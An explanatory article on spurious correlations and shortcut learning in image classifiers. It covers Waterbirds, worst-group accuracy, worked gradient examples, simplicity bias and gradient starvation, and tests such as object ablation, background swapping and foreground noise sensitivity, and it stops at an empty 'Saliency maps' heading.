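# Spurious correlations in image classification, and why small and off-centre objects make them worse

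## What it means for a classifier to be right for the wrong reason

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cow" or "snorkel". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled example pictures instead of following a programmer's rules. In those examples, cows mostly stand on grass and snorkels mostly appear in water, so a network can get the label right by using the surroundings. Researchers call such a link between surroundings and label a spurious correlation. A classifier that depends on one does well on pictures like those it learned from, but may fail on a cow on a beach. The risk grows when the object is small or far from the centre of the frame.

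### From pixels to a label

The network receives a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, is therefore 150,528 numbers. The network combines these, layer by layer, into one score for each category on a fixed list, and its answer is the category with the highest score. The input doesn't mark which pixels belong to the object named by the label and which belong to the background. Background here means everything else in the picture, including other objects.

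"Object detection" is also the name of a separate task, in which a program draws a box around every object it finds. A plain classifier draws no boxes. When we say that it detects a snorkel, we mean that it answers "snorkel" because there is a snorkel in the image. A correct answer alone doesn't show that the snorkel was the reason for it.

The standard collection for training and comparing classifiers is the part of ImageNet used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this collection, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, 50,000 for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers queried image search engines with the category names in several languages, then paid online workers to vote on whether each photograph showed the named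 object. The labels are accurate, with five errors found in a manual check of 1,500 test photographs.

Each photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows several things. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reproduces a typical photograph from the category "tench", a freshwater fish, in which a person poses with a catch. The list of categories contains neither "person" nor "angler", and the label doesn't indicate which part of the photograph is the tench. The organisers of the competition knew of this problem, and in 2011 they added a task in which the program also had to locate the object, to check that it had learned the object's appearance and not its context.

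Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the network settings that make the average penalty over the training pictures as small as possible:

average penalty = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here n is the number of training pictures, xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the network's scores for it, and ℓ a penalty that is large when the right label gets a low score. The computer runs a small batch of pictures through the network, calculates the penalty, adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that the formula has no separate term for the background. Two rules that give the same scores get the same penalty, whether they use the object or the background, and training often leads the network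 to use the background because it is the easier cue.

A core feature is a visible property of the object that makes the label true, such as a duck's webbed feet. A spurious feature, such as the water behind the duck, is correlated with the label in the training pictures but doesn't make it true. A shortcut is a decision rule based on spurious features, which works on data like the training data but fails when that correlation no longer holds.

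The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which includes a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes to new places, the network's performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to go by location.

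*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, finds that researchers still use "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" for the same underlying problem. It proposes a sensible distinction between a spurious correlation, which is in the data, and a shortcut, which arises when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) still complained that researchers mostly cite work from their own community.

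### The horse that read its questioner

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany who, in the early 1900s, appeared to do sums, read words and keep track of the calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes experiments showing that the horse relied on seeing a questioner who knew the answer. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner could see the card, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see it. He got 29 of 31 sums right when the questioners knew the answer and 3 of 31 when they did not. In tests with large blinders, he got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

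The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the cue at the wrong moment. He asked for 13, stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20.

At an ordinary performance the questioner knew the answer, so the cue matched the right answer. A hundred more performances would have added to the horse's record without testing his arithmetic. A classifier's usual test has the same weakness. Developers commonly split one collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so any correlation in the first is also in the second. As Delzer and Bender note, accuracy then stays high through both model selection and final evaluation. Unlike Hans, who could do no arithmetic at all, a trained network usually uses both the object and the background, so the question is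 how much it relies on each.

### Waterbirds, and what an average hides

Measuring how much a classifier relies on the background requires images in which the object and the background vary separately. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted each one onto a scene of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl were labelled "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. Waterbirds has become the standard small test of reliance on backgrounds.

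A group is the set of all pictures that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the training counts in the table below. The last column adds the result of labelling each picture by its background alone, with "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land.

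| Group | Training pictures | Share of all | Right by background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1,057 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 4,555 |

The rule ignores the bird, yet it labels 4,555 of 4,795 pictures correctly, or 95%. It mislabels all 240 pictures in the two minority groups, where the background points to the wrong label. Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the pictures. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the pictures, so a classifier could mislabel all of them and still score 98.8% if it labelled every other picture correctly.

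Worst-group accuracy avoids this by reporting only the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For the background rule, it is zero. Sagawa and colleagues applied both measures to ResNet-50, a widely used network already trained on other photographs, which they then trained on Waterbirds. With ordinary training, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped after one pass through the training pictures, the average was 93.8% and the worst group 6.7%, close to the pure background rule. From the averages alone, the second classifier would seem only slightly worse than the first.

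Average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. The dataset has 1,199 validation and 5,794 test pictures, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and in both sets half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water. Otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure. The background rule would get 50% on this test set. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training set when they compute the average, which would bring the rule's score back to 95%. Roder and Schweighofer weight every test picture equally. With ordinary training they got 93.6% overall and 74.9% on the worst group. When they left the 240 minority pictures out of training, these figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. Both are still well above what the background alone would give, so the network was still using some information from the birds.

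Worst-group figures for ordinary training (ERM) thus range from under 7% to about 75%, depending on how and for how long the researchers trained, so a single number from one paper is weak evidence about ERM in general. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also notes a known labelling error. Three species are labelled "waterbird" but should be labelled "landbird", so a classifier that correctly identifies one of them as a landbird is marked wrong.

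### When context is fair evidence

Context is still useful, and people use it too. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people respond faster to objects in their expected surroundings. But people do much better than classifiers when those surroundings are missing. A feature can also be useful without causing the label. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights, which go together because both depend on the moon. Someone could predict the tide fairly well by measuring the moonlight, even though neither causes the other.

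The Waterbirds counts show how strongly the background can affect a classifier's best guess. Among the training birds on land, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1. Suppose that, within each label, the background is unrelated to how the bird looks. To get the most right answers on such pictures, a classifier should then call a bird on land a waterbird only if its appearance is more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. A clear view of a pelican easily meets that threshold, but a brown smudge in the undergrowth doesn't, so "landbird" is the sensible guess. For the same reason, the decision depends more on the background when the object is small.

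Suppose the same classifier is used where each kind of bird appears as often on land as on water, and the overall mix is still 3,682 landbirds to 1,113 waterbirds. The background is no longer evidence of the kind of bird, so the classifier should call a bird on land a waterbird whenever its appearance favours that label by more than about 3.3 to 1. It still requires 62 to 1, so it will mislabel every waterbird on land whose appearance falls between those two ratios, even though its rule was the best available in the setting where it was trained.

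Relying on context is a fault if the correlation doesn't hold where people will use the model. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. It learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scans, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from other hospitals.

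*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduced. Waterbirds, for example, really do spend more time on water. If every waterbird photograph in a collection happened to carry one photographer's signature, that correlation would come from how the photographs were collected, and there would be little reason to expect it in another collection. The survey also notes that the task determines which features are relevant. If the task were to sort birds by the habitat in the picture, the background would be the core feature and the plumage would be spurious.

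*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces another dataset with planted backgrounds, defines harm differently. It accepts that spurious features are often harmless, and counts one as harmful when it can trigger the label by itself, with no object in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues mention such a case, a network that could caption an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. This criterion is attractive because it can be applied without predicting how the classifier will be used. However, it misses some harmful cases, since a background too weak to trigger a label by itself can still outweigh the evidence from a bird that is hard to see.

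It is harder to say in advance what the conditions of use will be, and researchers seldom do. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found that the most common complaint about spurious correlations, made in 44% of the papers, was that they fail to generalise to new data. But the researchers rarely specified which new data they meant. No rule can hold under every conceivable condition, so the complaint is incomplete unless they state which conditions matter.

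Worst-group accuracy is a partial solution when nobody knows how often waterbirds will appear on land. A classifier's average accuracy on any mixture of the four Waterbirds groups is a weighted average of its accuracies on the individual groups, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. The worst-group figure is therefore a lower bound on average accuracy, but only for pictures like those in the four groups, which do not include, for example, a gull in a car park.

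## Why training settles on the easier cue

Training lowers the average penalty in small steps, and each step makes the largest changes to the weights that reduce the penalty fastest at that moment. The model therefore learns a strong, frequent cue faster at first than a weaker one, even if the weaker one is always right. Once the strong cue has removed most of the penalty, little is left to drive learning of the weaker one. Both effects appear in a classifier with only two weights.

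### Two features, step by step

Suppose two numbers describe each picture of a bird. The core feature is +0.2 for every waterbird and −0.2 for every landbird. The spurious feature is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and agrees with the label in 95% of pictures. The core feature is always right but weak, as it might be for a bird that fills few pixels. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds the results:

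score = w_core × core feature + w_spur × spurious feature

A positive score means the classifier predicts "waterbird". The margin m equals the score if the picture shows a waterbird and the negative of the score if it shows a landbird, so m is positive when the classifier is right. The penalty is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the remaining error on a picture is r = 1/(1 + e^m). The remaining error is 0.5 when m is zero, close to 0 when the classifier is confidently right, and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong.

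The gradient shows how fast the penalty changes with each weight. Written so that a positive value raises the weight, the two gradients are:

core gradient = 0.2 × (0.95 × r_maj + 0.05 × r_min)

spurious gradient = 0.95 × r_maj − 0.05 × r_min

Here r_maj is the remaining error on majority pictures, where background and label agree, and r_min is the error on minority pictures. Both weights start at zero, so both errors are 0.5, and the gradient is 0.1 for the core weight and 0.45 for the spurious weight. The spurious weight therefore grows 4.5 times as fast as the core weight at first. The minority pictures reduce the spurious gradient only from 0.5 to 0.45, while the core feature's weakness reduces the core gradient from 0.5 to 0.1.

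The table shows the calculation with a step size of 1. The fourth column is the core feature's contribution to the margin, which is the core weight times 0.2.

| Step | Spurious weight | Core weight | Core contribution | Core gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| 60 | 2.67 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.018 |
| 600 | 1.82 | 9.1 | 1.82 | 0.010 |

The core gradient falls because majority pictures supplied 95% of it at the start, and the background soon makes the classifier confident about them. If the core weight were held at zero, the spurious weight would settle at ln 19, or 2.94. The error would then be 0.05 on majority pictures and 0.95 on minority pictures, and the core gradient would be 0.019, less than a fifth of its initial value. The minority pictures have large errors, but there are too few of them to offset the drop.

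The classifier doesn't get minority pictures right until about step 600, when the core contribution exceeds the spurious weight. Without the spurious feature, it would have classified every picture correctly after one step. With unlimited training, the spurious weight levels off near 1.47 while the core weight keeps growing. If the background agreed with the label in every training picture, the core weight would stay at a fifth of the spurious weight, and the classifier would always label a waterbird on land as a landbird.

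A neural network can also memorise the minority pictures, for instance by using an odd branch behind one bird. This removes their error and their contribution to the gradient without improving the network's use of the core feature.

### Simplicity bias

The spurious feature in this example has an advantage because it is strong, but a feature can also have an advantage because a simple rule is enough to use it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to separate the classes with that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs only one threshold, while a "slab" feature needs several because the two classes alternate in bands along its axis. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce networks that use the simplest feature available.

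In its main image experiment, "The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" stacked a handwritten digit and a small photograph in each picture. One class always combined a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Four standard networks trained on 50,000 such pictures and were then tested with either the digits or the photographs shuffled among the test pictures. Shuffling the photographs made no difference to accuracy, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. The photographs weren't too hard to learn, since one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

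A second experiment is closer to the two-feature example because the simple feature was less reliable. One linear feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and each of many seven-band features predicted it every time. Networks trained without the linear feature scored 100% on test data. Networks of six sizes trained with the linear feature scored only 94% to 95%, and fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled that feature. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the cases that the linear feature could not predict.

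Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a three-band feature. Although both features predict the label perfectly, training makes the weights on the linear feature larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs.

These datasets make the contrast between easy and hard features very large. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such partly artificial data because they had no general definition of a feature. For ordinary photographs, nobody can count how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate ducks from hens by their feet.

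### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for what happens when one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. The frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when the two features differ in strength and learning one affects how the network learns the other. The proof assumes two classes and an extremely wide network, whose output is almost a linear function of its weights.

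A basic experiment used points in a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. In one version no straight line could separate the crescents, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. Moving the points slightly opened a narrow gap for a straight line. The network then used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training didn't restore the curve, and neither did weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or a different optimiser.

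If models rely on the spurious cue because confident majority examples stop contributing to the gradient, limiting confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with "spectral decoupling", which adds a penalty on the square of the score. In the two-feature example, the loss plus this penalty is smallest when all pictures have the same margin, which requires the weight on the spurious feature to be exactly zero.

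Spectral decoupling was tested on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits labelled "low" (0 to 4) or "high" (5 to 9). The colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. Another task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2%, but average accuracy fell by three points.

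This is good evidence that limiting confidence changes which features a network uses, but weaker evidence that starvation caused the original failure. In Colored MNIST, 25% of the images have wrong labels, so a network that read every digit correctly would match only 75% of the training labels. Colour was the better predictor in training, so any method that minimises average penalty should have used it. The researchers also tuned the digit experiment with access to the test conditions, and the hair experiment had four settings to tune.

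### A proof for a network that must learn XOR

The calculations so far concern a linear classifier or a nearly linear network. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a network that has to build its own core feature. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual way to train a network, using small random batches of data.

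Each example is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so no linear rule can solve the task. The third number is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in most examples. The remaining numbers are random. The network has two layers, which are trained together on fresh examples at every step.

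The main theorem covers training that lasts on the order of ln(d)/η steps, where η is the step size. An earlier proof showed that this is long enough to learn XOR when there is no spurious feature. When the spurious feature is present, the network's final accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows, with probability approaching 1.

The proof divides training into phases that resemble the table above. In the first, which is very short, the signs of the weights in the two layers line up. The weights on the third number then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow too, but from a starting value smaller by a factor of about √d. By the time the network has large margins on the majority, the gradient for the XOR weights has become exponentially small.

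The theorem's assumptions are strict. The starting weights must be small, and each batch must contain many more than d examples. Most importantly, the minority's share of the data must shrink towards zero faster than 1/ln(d) as the number of inputs increases, so the theorem doesn't cover a dataset whose minority stays at 5%.

### When the core feature catches up

For a minority of fixed size, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation. With 100 inputs and a 10% minority, the XOR weights stayed small. With a larger minority, several neurons began to use XOR at around step 500. As in the two-feature example, the spurious weights rose, then fell without disappearing. The two features ended up in separate sets of neurons.

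In their calculation for a single neuron, once the network has learned the spurious feature, the XOR weights grow at a rate proportional to 2q(1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/q), where q is the minority's share. This expression equals 0.28 for a 5% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so learning takes about three times as long with the 1% minority.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had already reported such late learning in small networks trained on artificial data with an endless supply of new examples. The networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time. The paper also showed that learning the spurious feature multiplies the gradient for the core feature by 4p(1 − p), where p is the rate of agreement. This factor is 0.19 at 95% agreement, which matches the fall from 0.1 to 0.019 in the two-feature example,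 and 0.04 at 99%.

Networks do not always learn the spurious feature before the core feature, however. When Qiu and colleagues built both features out of a series of easier parts, the networks learned the two side by side. The researchers consider this case closer to real data than one in which networks learn the spurious feature first and the core feature much later.

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Truong and Truong, 2026) proposes a general law for when a network abandons a shortcut. In this theory, the shortcut needs larger weights than the proper solution, and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until the network switches to the proper solution. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. But the assumption about weights is doubtful. In the two-feature example, the core feature needs weights five times as large as the shortcut's to have the same effect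 on the score, and the paper is inconsistent about which of the two solutions needs larger weights.

Their experiments are more useful than the law. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with coloured borders added, and tested them on pictures without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when the border colour matched the category in half the training pictures, 74.8% when it matched in 80%, and 58.5% when it matched in 95%. When it always matched, accuracy was 10.2%, no better than guessing. This agrees with the two-feature example, where the classifier never recovers if there are no minority pictures. They did not find the predicted link between weight decay and delay.

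### Longer training, larger networks and stronger regularisation

Longer training helps when the data include enough minority examples and the network can't simply memorise them. The Waterbirds results of Sagawa and colleagues fit this pattern, since worst-group accuracy was far higher after full training than after a single pass. But real training sets are finite, and when Qiu and colleagues limited the number of examples, slower learning of the core feature also meant lower final accuracy.

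Stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on large weights, can make the problem permanent. If 0.005 × (w_core² + w_spur²) is added to the penalty in the two-feature example, training ends with a core weight of about 2.1 and a spurious weight of about 2.2. The core contribution is only 0.43, so the classifier gets every minority picture wrong however long training continues. The penalty limits the core feature more because that feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

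Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a related result in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They measure reliance on the background by replacing the object, for example putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and checking how far the output still follows the original label. In linear regression with plenty of data and no weight decay, reliance is zero on average. It rises with weight decay, and falls again only when the penalty is so strong that it shrinks all outputs. Under their conditions, the weight decay that gives the best ordinary test results lies in the range where reliance is still rising. A developer who tunes weight decay on ordinary test data will therefore get a model that relies to some extent on the background.

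The evidence from deeper networks is mixed. In Truong and Truong's border experiments, a small network scored 58% to 69% on borderless pictures with the weakest weight decay and 26% to 44% with the strongest. ResNet-18, a larger standard network, scored 78.1% with a middle setting, 73.9% with weaker weight decay and 74.7% with stronger. Some regularisation can evidently help a deep network, but there is no good reason to expect that adding more will remove a shortcut.

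Changing the network's size doesn't reliably remove the bias either. Shah and colleagues found the same bias in a network with 2,000 hidden units, even when 249 complex features competed with one simple one. Bombari and Mondelli give a possible reason: a very wide model with random, fixed first-layer weights behaves like linear regression with extra weight decay, so it relies on the background even when the developer adds no weight decay. Qiu and colleagues showed that neurons which have learned the spurious feature can stop responding to the core feature, so a very small network may have too few neurons left to learn the core feature.

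Batch size may affect which feature a network learns. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, concluded that training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the core feature. On a version of Colored MNIST, smaller batches reduced the bias, and random noise added to the images increased it. The XOR theorem, in which SGD learns the shortcut, does not necessarily contradict this, because it requires batches so large that little randomness remains. Li and colleagues also assume that separate parts of the network handle the two features. Small batches do not guarantee that a network will learn the core feature, since Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search for better settings and still found complete reliance on the simple feature.

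### From two numbers to a photograph

The theories explain why training favours an easy cue, but they predict that a network will ignore the object in a photograph more completely than it does in practice. On Waterbirds, for example, ordinary training usually produces a network that uses both the bird and the background.

One likely reason is that developers usually start from a network already trained on a large collection of other photographs, whereas the weights in the two-feature example begin at zero and those in the XOR theorem begin at small random values. A pretrained network has features for beaks and feathers before training on Waterbirds begins. Truong and Truong trained a small six-layer network on Waterbirds and got worst-group accuracy of only 7% to 9% at every level of weight decay. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% with a pretrained ResNet-50. The networks also differ greatly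 in size, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

The models also keep the two features in separate inputs. With a photograph, however, the same early layers process the bird and the water, and a brown patch could be feathers or mud. Photographs usually contain many spurious features, and the XOR theorem covers only one. Finally, the core feature in the two-feature example has a strength of 0.2 in every picture, but a real bird may fill the frame in one photograph and cover a few dozen pixels in the next.

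## How to test whether a classifier uses the object

Waterbirds is easy to test on because its makers chose the background behind every bird. An ordinary photograph of a snorkeller has no matching version that shows the same snorkel on a kitchen table. To test whether a classifier uses the snorkel, researchers have to edit the photograph, or find real photographs that show a snorkel without its usual surroundings or those surroundings without a snorkel, and see whether the prediction changes.

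Most of the editing tests need a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) paid online workers to outline the objects in 15 ImageNet categories with unusually strong spurious cues. Five workers outlined each validation picture, and the final mask kept the pixels that most of them had marked. On check pictures with known outlines, the workers averaged 0.76 on intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) made masks for all of ImageNet automatically, and the boxes around those masks also had an average IoU of 0.76 with boxes drawn by people. Mask errors matter most for small objects. A strip two pixels wide along the edge is negligible for a bird that fills the frame, but it is over a third of the area of a ball 20 pixels across.

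### Removing the object

Object ablation means removing or covering the object in each picture, running the classifier again, and measuring the share of pictures that still get the original label. A high share means the background alone is enough to produce the label.

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi covered the object in three ways. Painting only the object's pixels grey leaves its silhouette, and a snorkel-shaped grey patch is still evidence of a snorkel. Painting the whole bounding box (the upright rectangle around the object) grey hides the shape but also covers some of the background. Filling the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture avoids the grey patch but leaves seams, and the copied piece may add more of the water that served as the cue.

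Inpainting fills the hole with plausible content, which looks more natural than a grey box, though any shadow or reflection outside the mask remains. If the object is large, the inpainting model generates most of the new picture. Nauen and colleagues used two models built to remove objects from photographs, LaMa and Attentive Eraser. They discarded backgrounds that were at least 80% inpainted, about a tenth of the total.

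The usual objection to ablation is that the classifier may be reacting to the edit, because edited pictures are unlike anything in its training set. Researchers call this missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) explains why it affects convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. These networks slide small filters over the complete grid of pixels, so masked pixels have to be filled with something. Among the paper's eight example pictures, ResNet-50 mistook a partly masked corgi for a doormat and a partly masked tennis ball for a mousetrap. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, called tokens, and can process it with some tokens left out. Transformers classified the same pictures correctly when the masked tokens were dropped. The researchers chose the pictures as illustrations, so we can't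 tell from them how common the problem is.

The objection is much stronger when accuracy collapses after ablation than when the classifier keeps predicting the original label. A collapse could be caused by the missing object or by the strange grey patch. But if the classifier still predicts "snorkel", the strangeness of the picture is an unlikely explanation, because a confused classifier with 1,000 categories would rarely pick the original label by chance. The patch's silhouette could still reveal the object's shape, so it helps to compare several covers. In *Hard ImageNet*, an unmodified transformer kept the original label more than half the time under all three. A further control is to place the same grey box over an equal area of background in the intact photograph. If this reduces accuracy as much as covering the object does, the drop is weak evidence that the classifier uses the object.

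Even a clean result needs careful interpretation, because an ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option. "Snorkel" may be the highest-scoring label for a swimmer's face in the sea even if its score is low. Recording how far the label's score falls, as well as whether it stays the top label, distinguishes a weak prediction from a strong one. Chance accuracy also depends on the number of categories. Random guessing is right 0.1% of the time with 1,000 categories and 6.7% of the time with 15.

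The reverse edit removes the background. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this with RIVAL10, their collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten everyday categories, each with an object mask. Painting the background grey reduced accuracy most for ResNets trained on pictures with small, deliberately misleading changes (adversarial training) and for networks trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph. The researchers then refitted each network's last layer on greyed pictures. Even then, only the transformers' features supported high accuracy. The other networks' losses therefore did not come only from a last layer untrained on grey backgrounds, although their earlier layers had still never trained on such pictures.

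A network may be able to label an image "snorkel" from either the water alone or the snorkel alone. Removing one of them can't show which determines the prediction when the two correspond to different labels.

### Swapping the background

Background swapping places an object in front of a background from another category, so that the object and background suggest different labels. The best-known early test is ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2020. It uses nine categories drawn from ImageNet, with masks to cut out the objects, and compares accuracy on original backgrounds with accuracy on random ones. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports that Xiao and colleagues found that vision models could fail when only the background changed, and that robustness to backgrounds could matter for performance on unfamiliar data in general. The 2021 paper tested newer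 models and found a vision transformer more robust than BiT, a family of large convolutional networks. These results describe the models of their time, but researchers still use the test's design.

A fall in accuracy between an original photograph and a pasted one has two possible causes: the new background lacks the helpful cue, or the pasting has damaged the picture. Pasting in both conditions separates them. Nauen and colleagues cut every object out, inpaint the hole it leaves, and paste objects onto the resulting backgrounds. In one condition the background comes from the object's own category, and in the other from any category. Background robustness compares the two:

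background robustness = accuracy with backgrounds from all categories / accuracy with backgrounds from the same category

A value of 1 means the change of background made no difference on average, and 0.9 means the classifier lost a tenth of its accuracy. Some reports may instead use the gap in percentage points, but this makes classifiers with low accuracy look less affected by the change. A fall from 80% to 72% and a fall from 40% to 36% both give a ratio of 0.9, but the gaps are eight and four points.

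Removing the old object from each background also prevents the test from counting a correct answer as an error. If a researcher pastes a dog onto a photograph that still contains a cat, a classifier that answers "cat" may have recognised the cat and not necessarily relied on the surrounding scene.

*ForAug*'s cleaning has a cost, however. The procedure makes up to three candidate masks for each picture and scores each resulting pair of object and background, using six trained classifiers. One part of the score is

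log(1 − average probability of the true category, given the background alone)

which is low when the background still suggests the category. The procedure therefore tends to keep the versions with the weakest background cues. That is sensible for making training pictures, but in a test it probably leads to an underestimate of how much the classifier gains from an untouched background.

### Adding noise to one region at a time

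Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) avoids removing anything. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues add random noise to every pixel of the object and measure accuracy, a_fg. They then add noise of the same strength to the background only and measure accuracy again, a_bg. If the classifier depends mainly on the object, noise on the object should do more harm, and a_bg should be higher than a_fg. With ā as the average of the two accuracies,

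RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with that average. If the two accuracies average 0.9, for example, they can't be further apart than 1.0 and 0.8. RFS therefore runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

| Accuracy, noisy background | Accuracy, noisy object | Average | RFS |
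|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.33 |
| 95% | 75% | 85% | 0.67 |
| 99.5% | 98.5% | 99% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | −0.33 |

RFS is informative only when the noise is strong enough to cause a fair number of errors. In the third row of these invented figures, the noise has hardly any effect, yet a one-point difference, which might be chance, gives a higher RFS than the 20-point difference in the first row. The RIVAL10 experiments used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values, and ten random draws at each level for each of about 5,000 test pictures.

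Every model in the study classified at least 90% of clean RIVAL10 pictures correctly, yet their RFS differed widely. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values, far below ordinary ResNets. Contrastive training, which teaches a network to match related pictures or a picture with its caption, also lowered RFS. Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger, while ResNets stayed about the same. The effect of noise also depended on the category. For ships, noise in the background often reduced accuracy more than noise on the ship.

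RFS is harder to interpret when the object is small. If an object fills 4% of the picture, the background has 24 times as many pixels, so equal noise per pixel gives the background 24 times as much total noise (the sum of its squares). RFS may then be low simply because the object received so little noise. Both regions can instead be given the same total, but then the noise on each pixel of the object must be almost five times as strong as in the background, which can make a small object unrecognisable. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues repeated their analysis with fixed totals and got similar results, but the objects in their photographs were mostly large. For small objects the two versions are biased in opposite directions, so a conclusion is safe only if it holds under both.

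### Saliency maps

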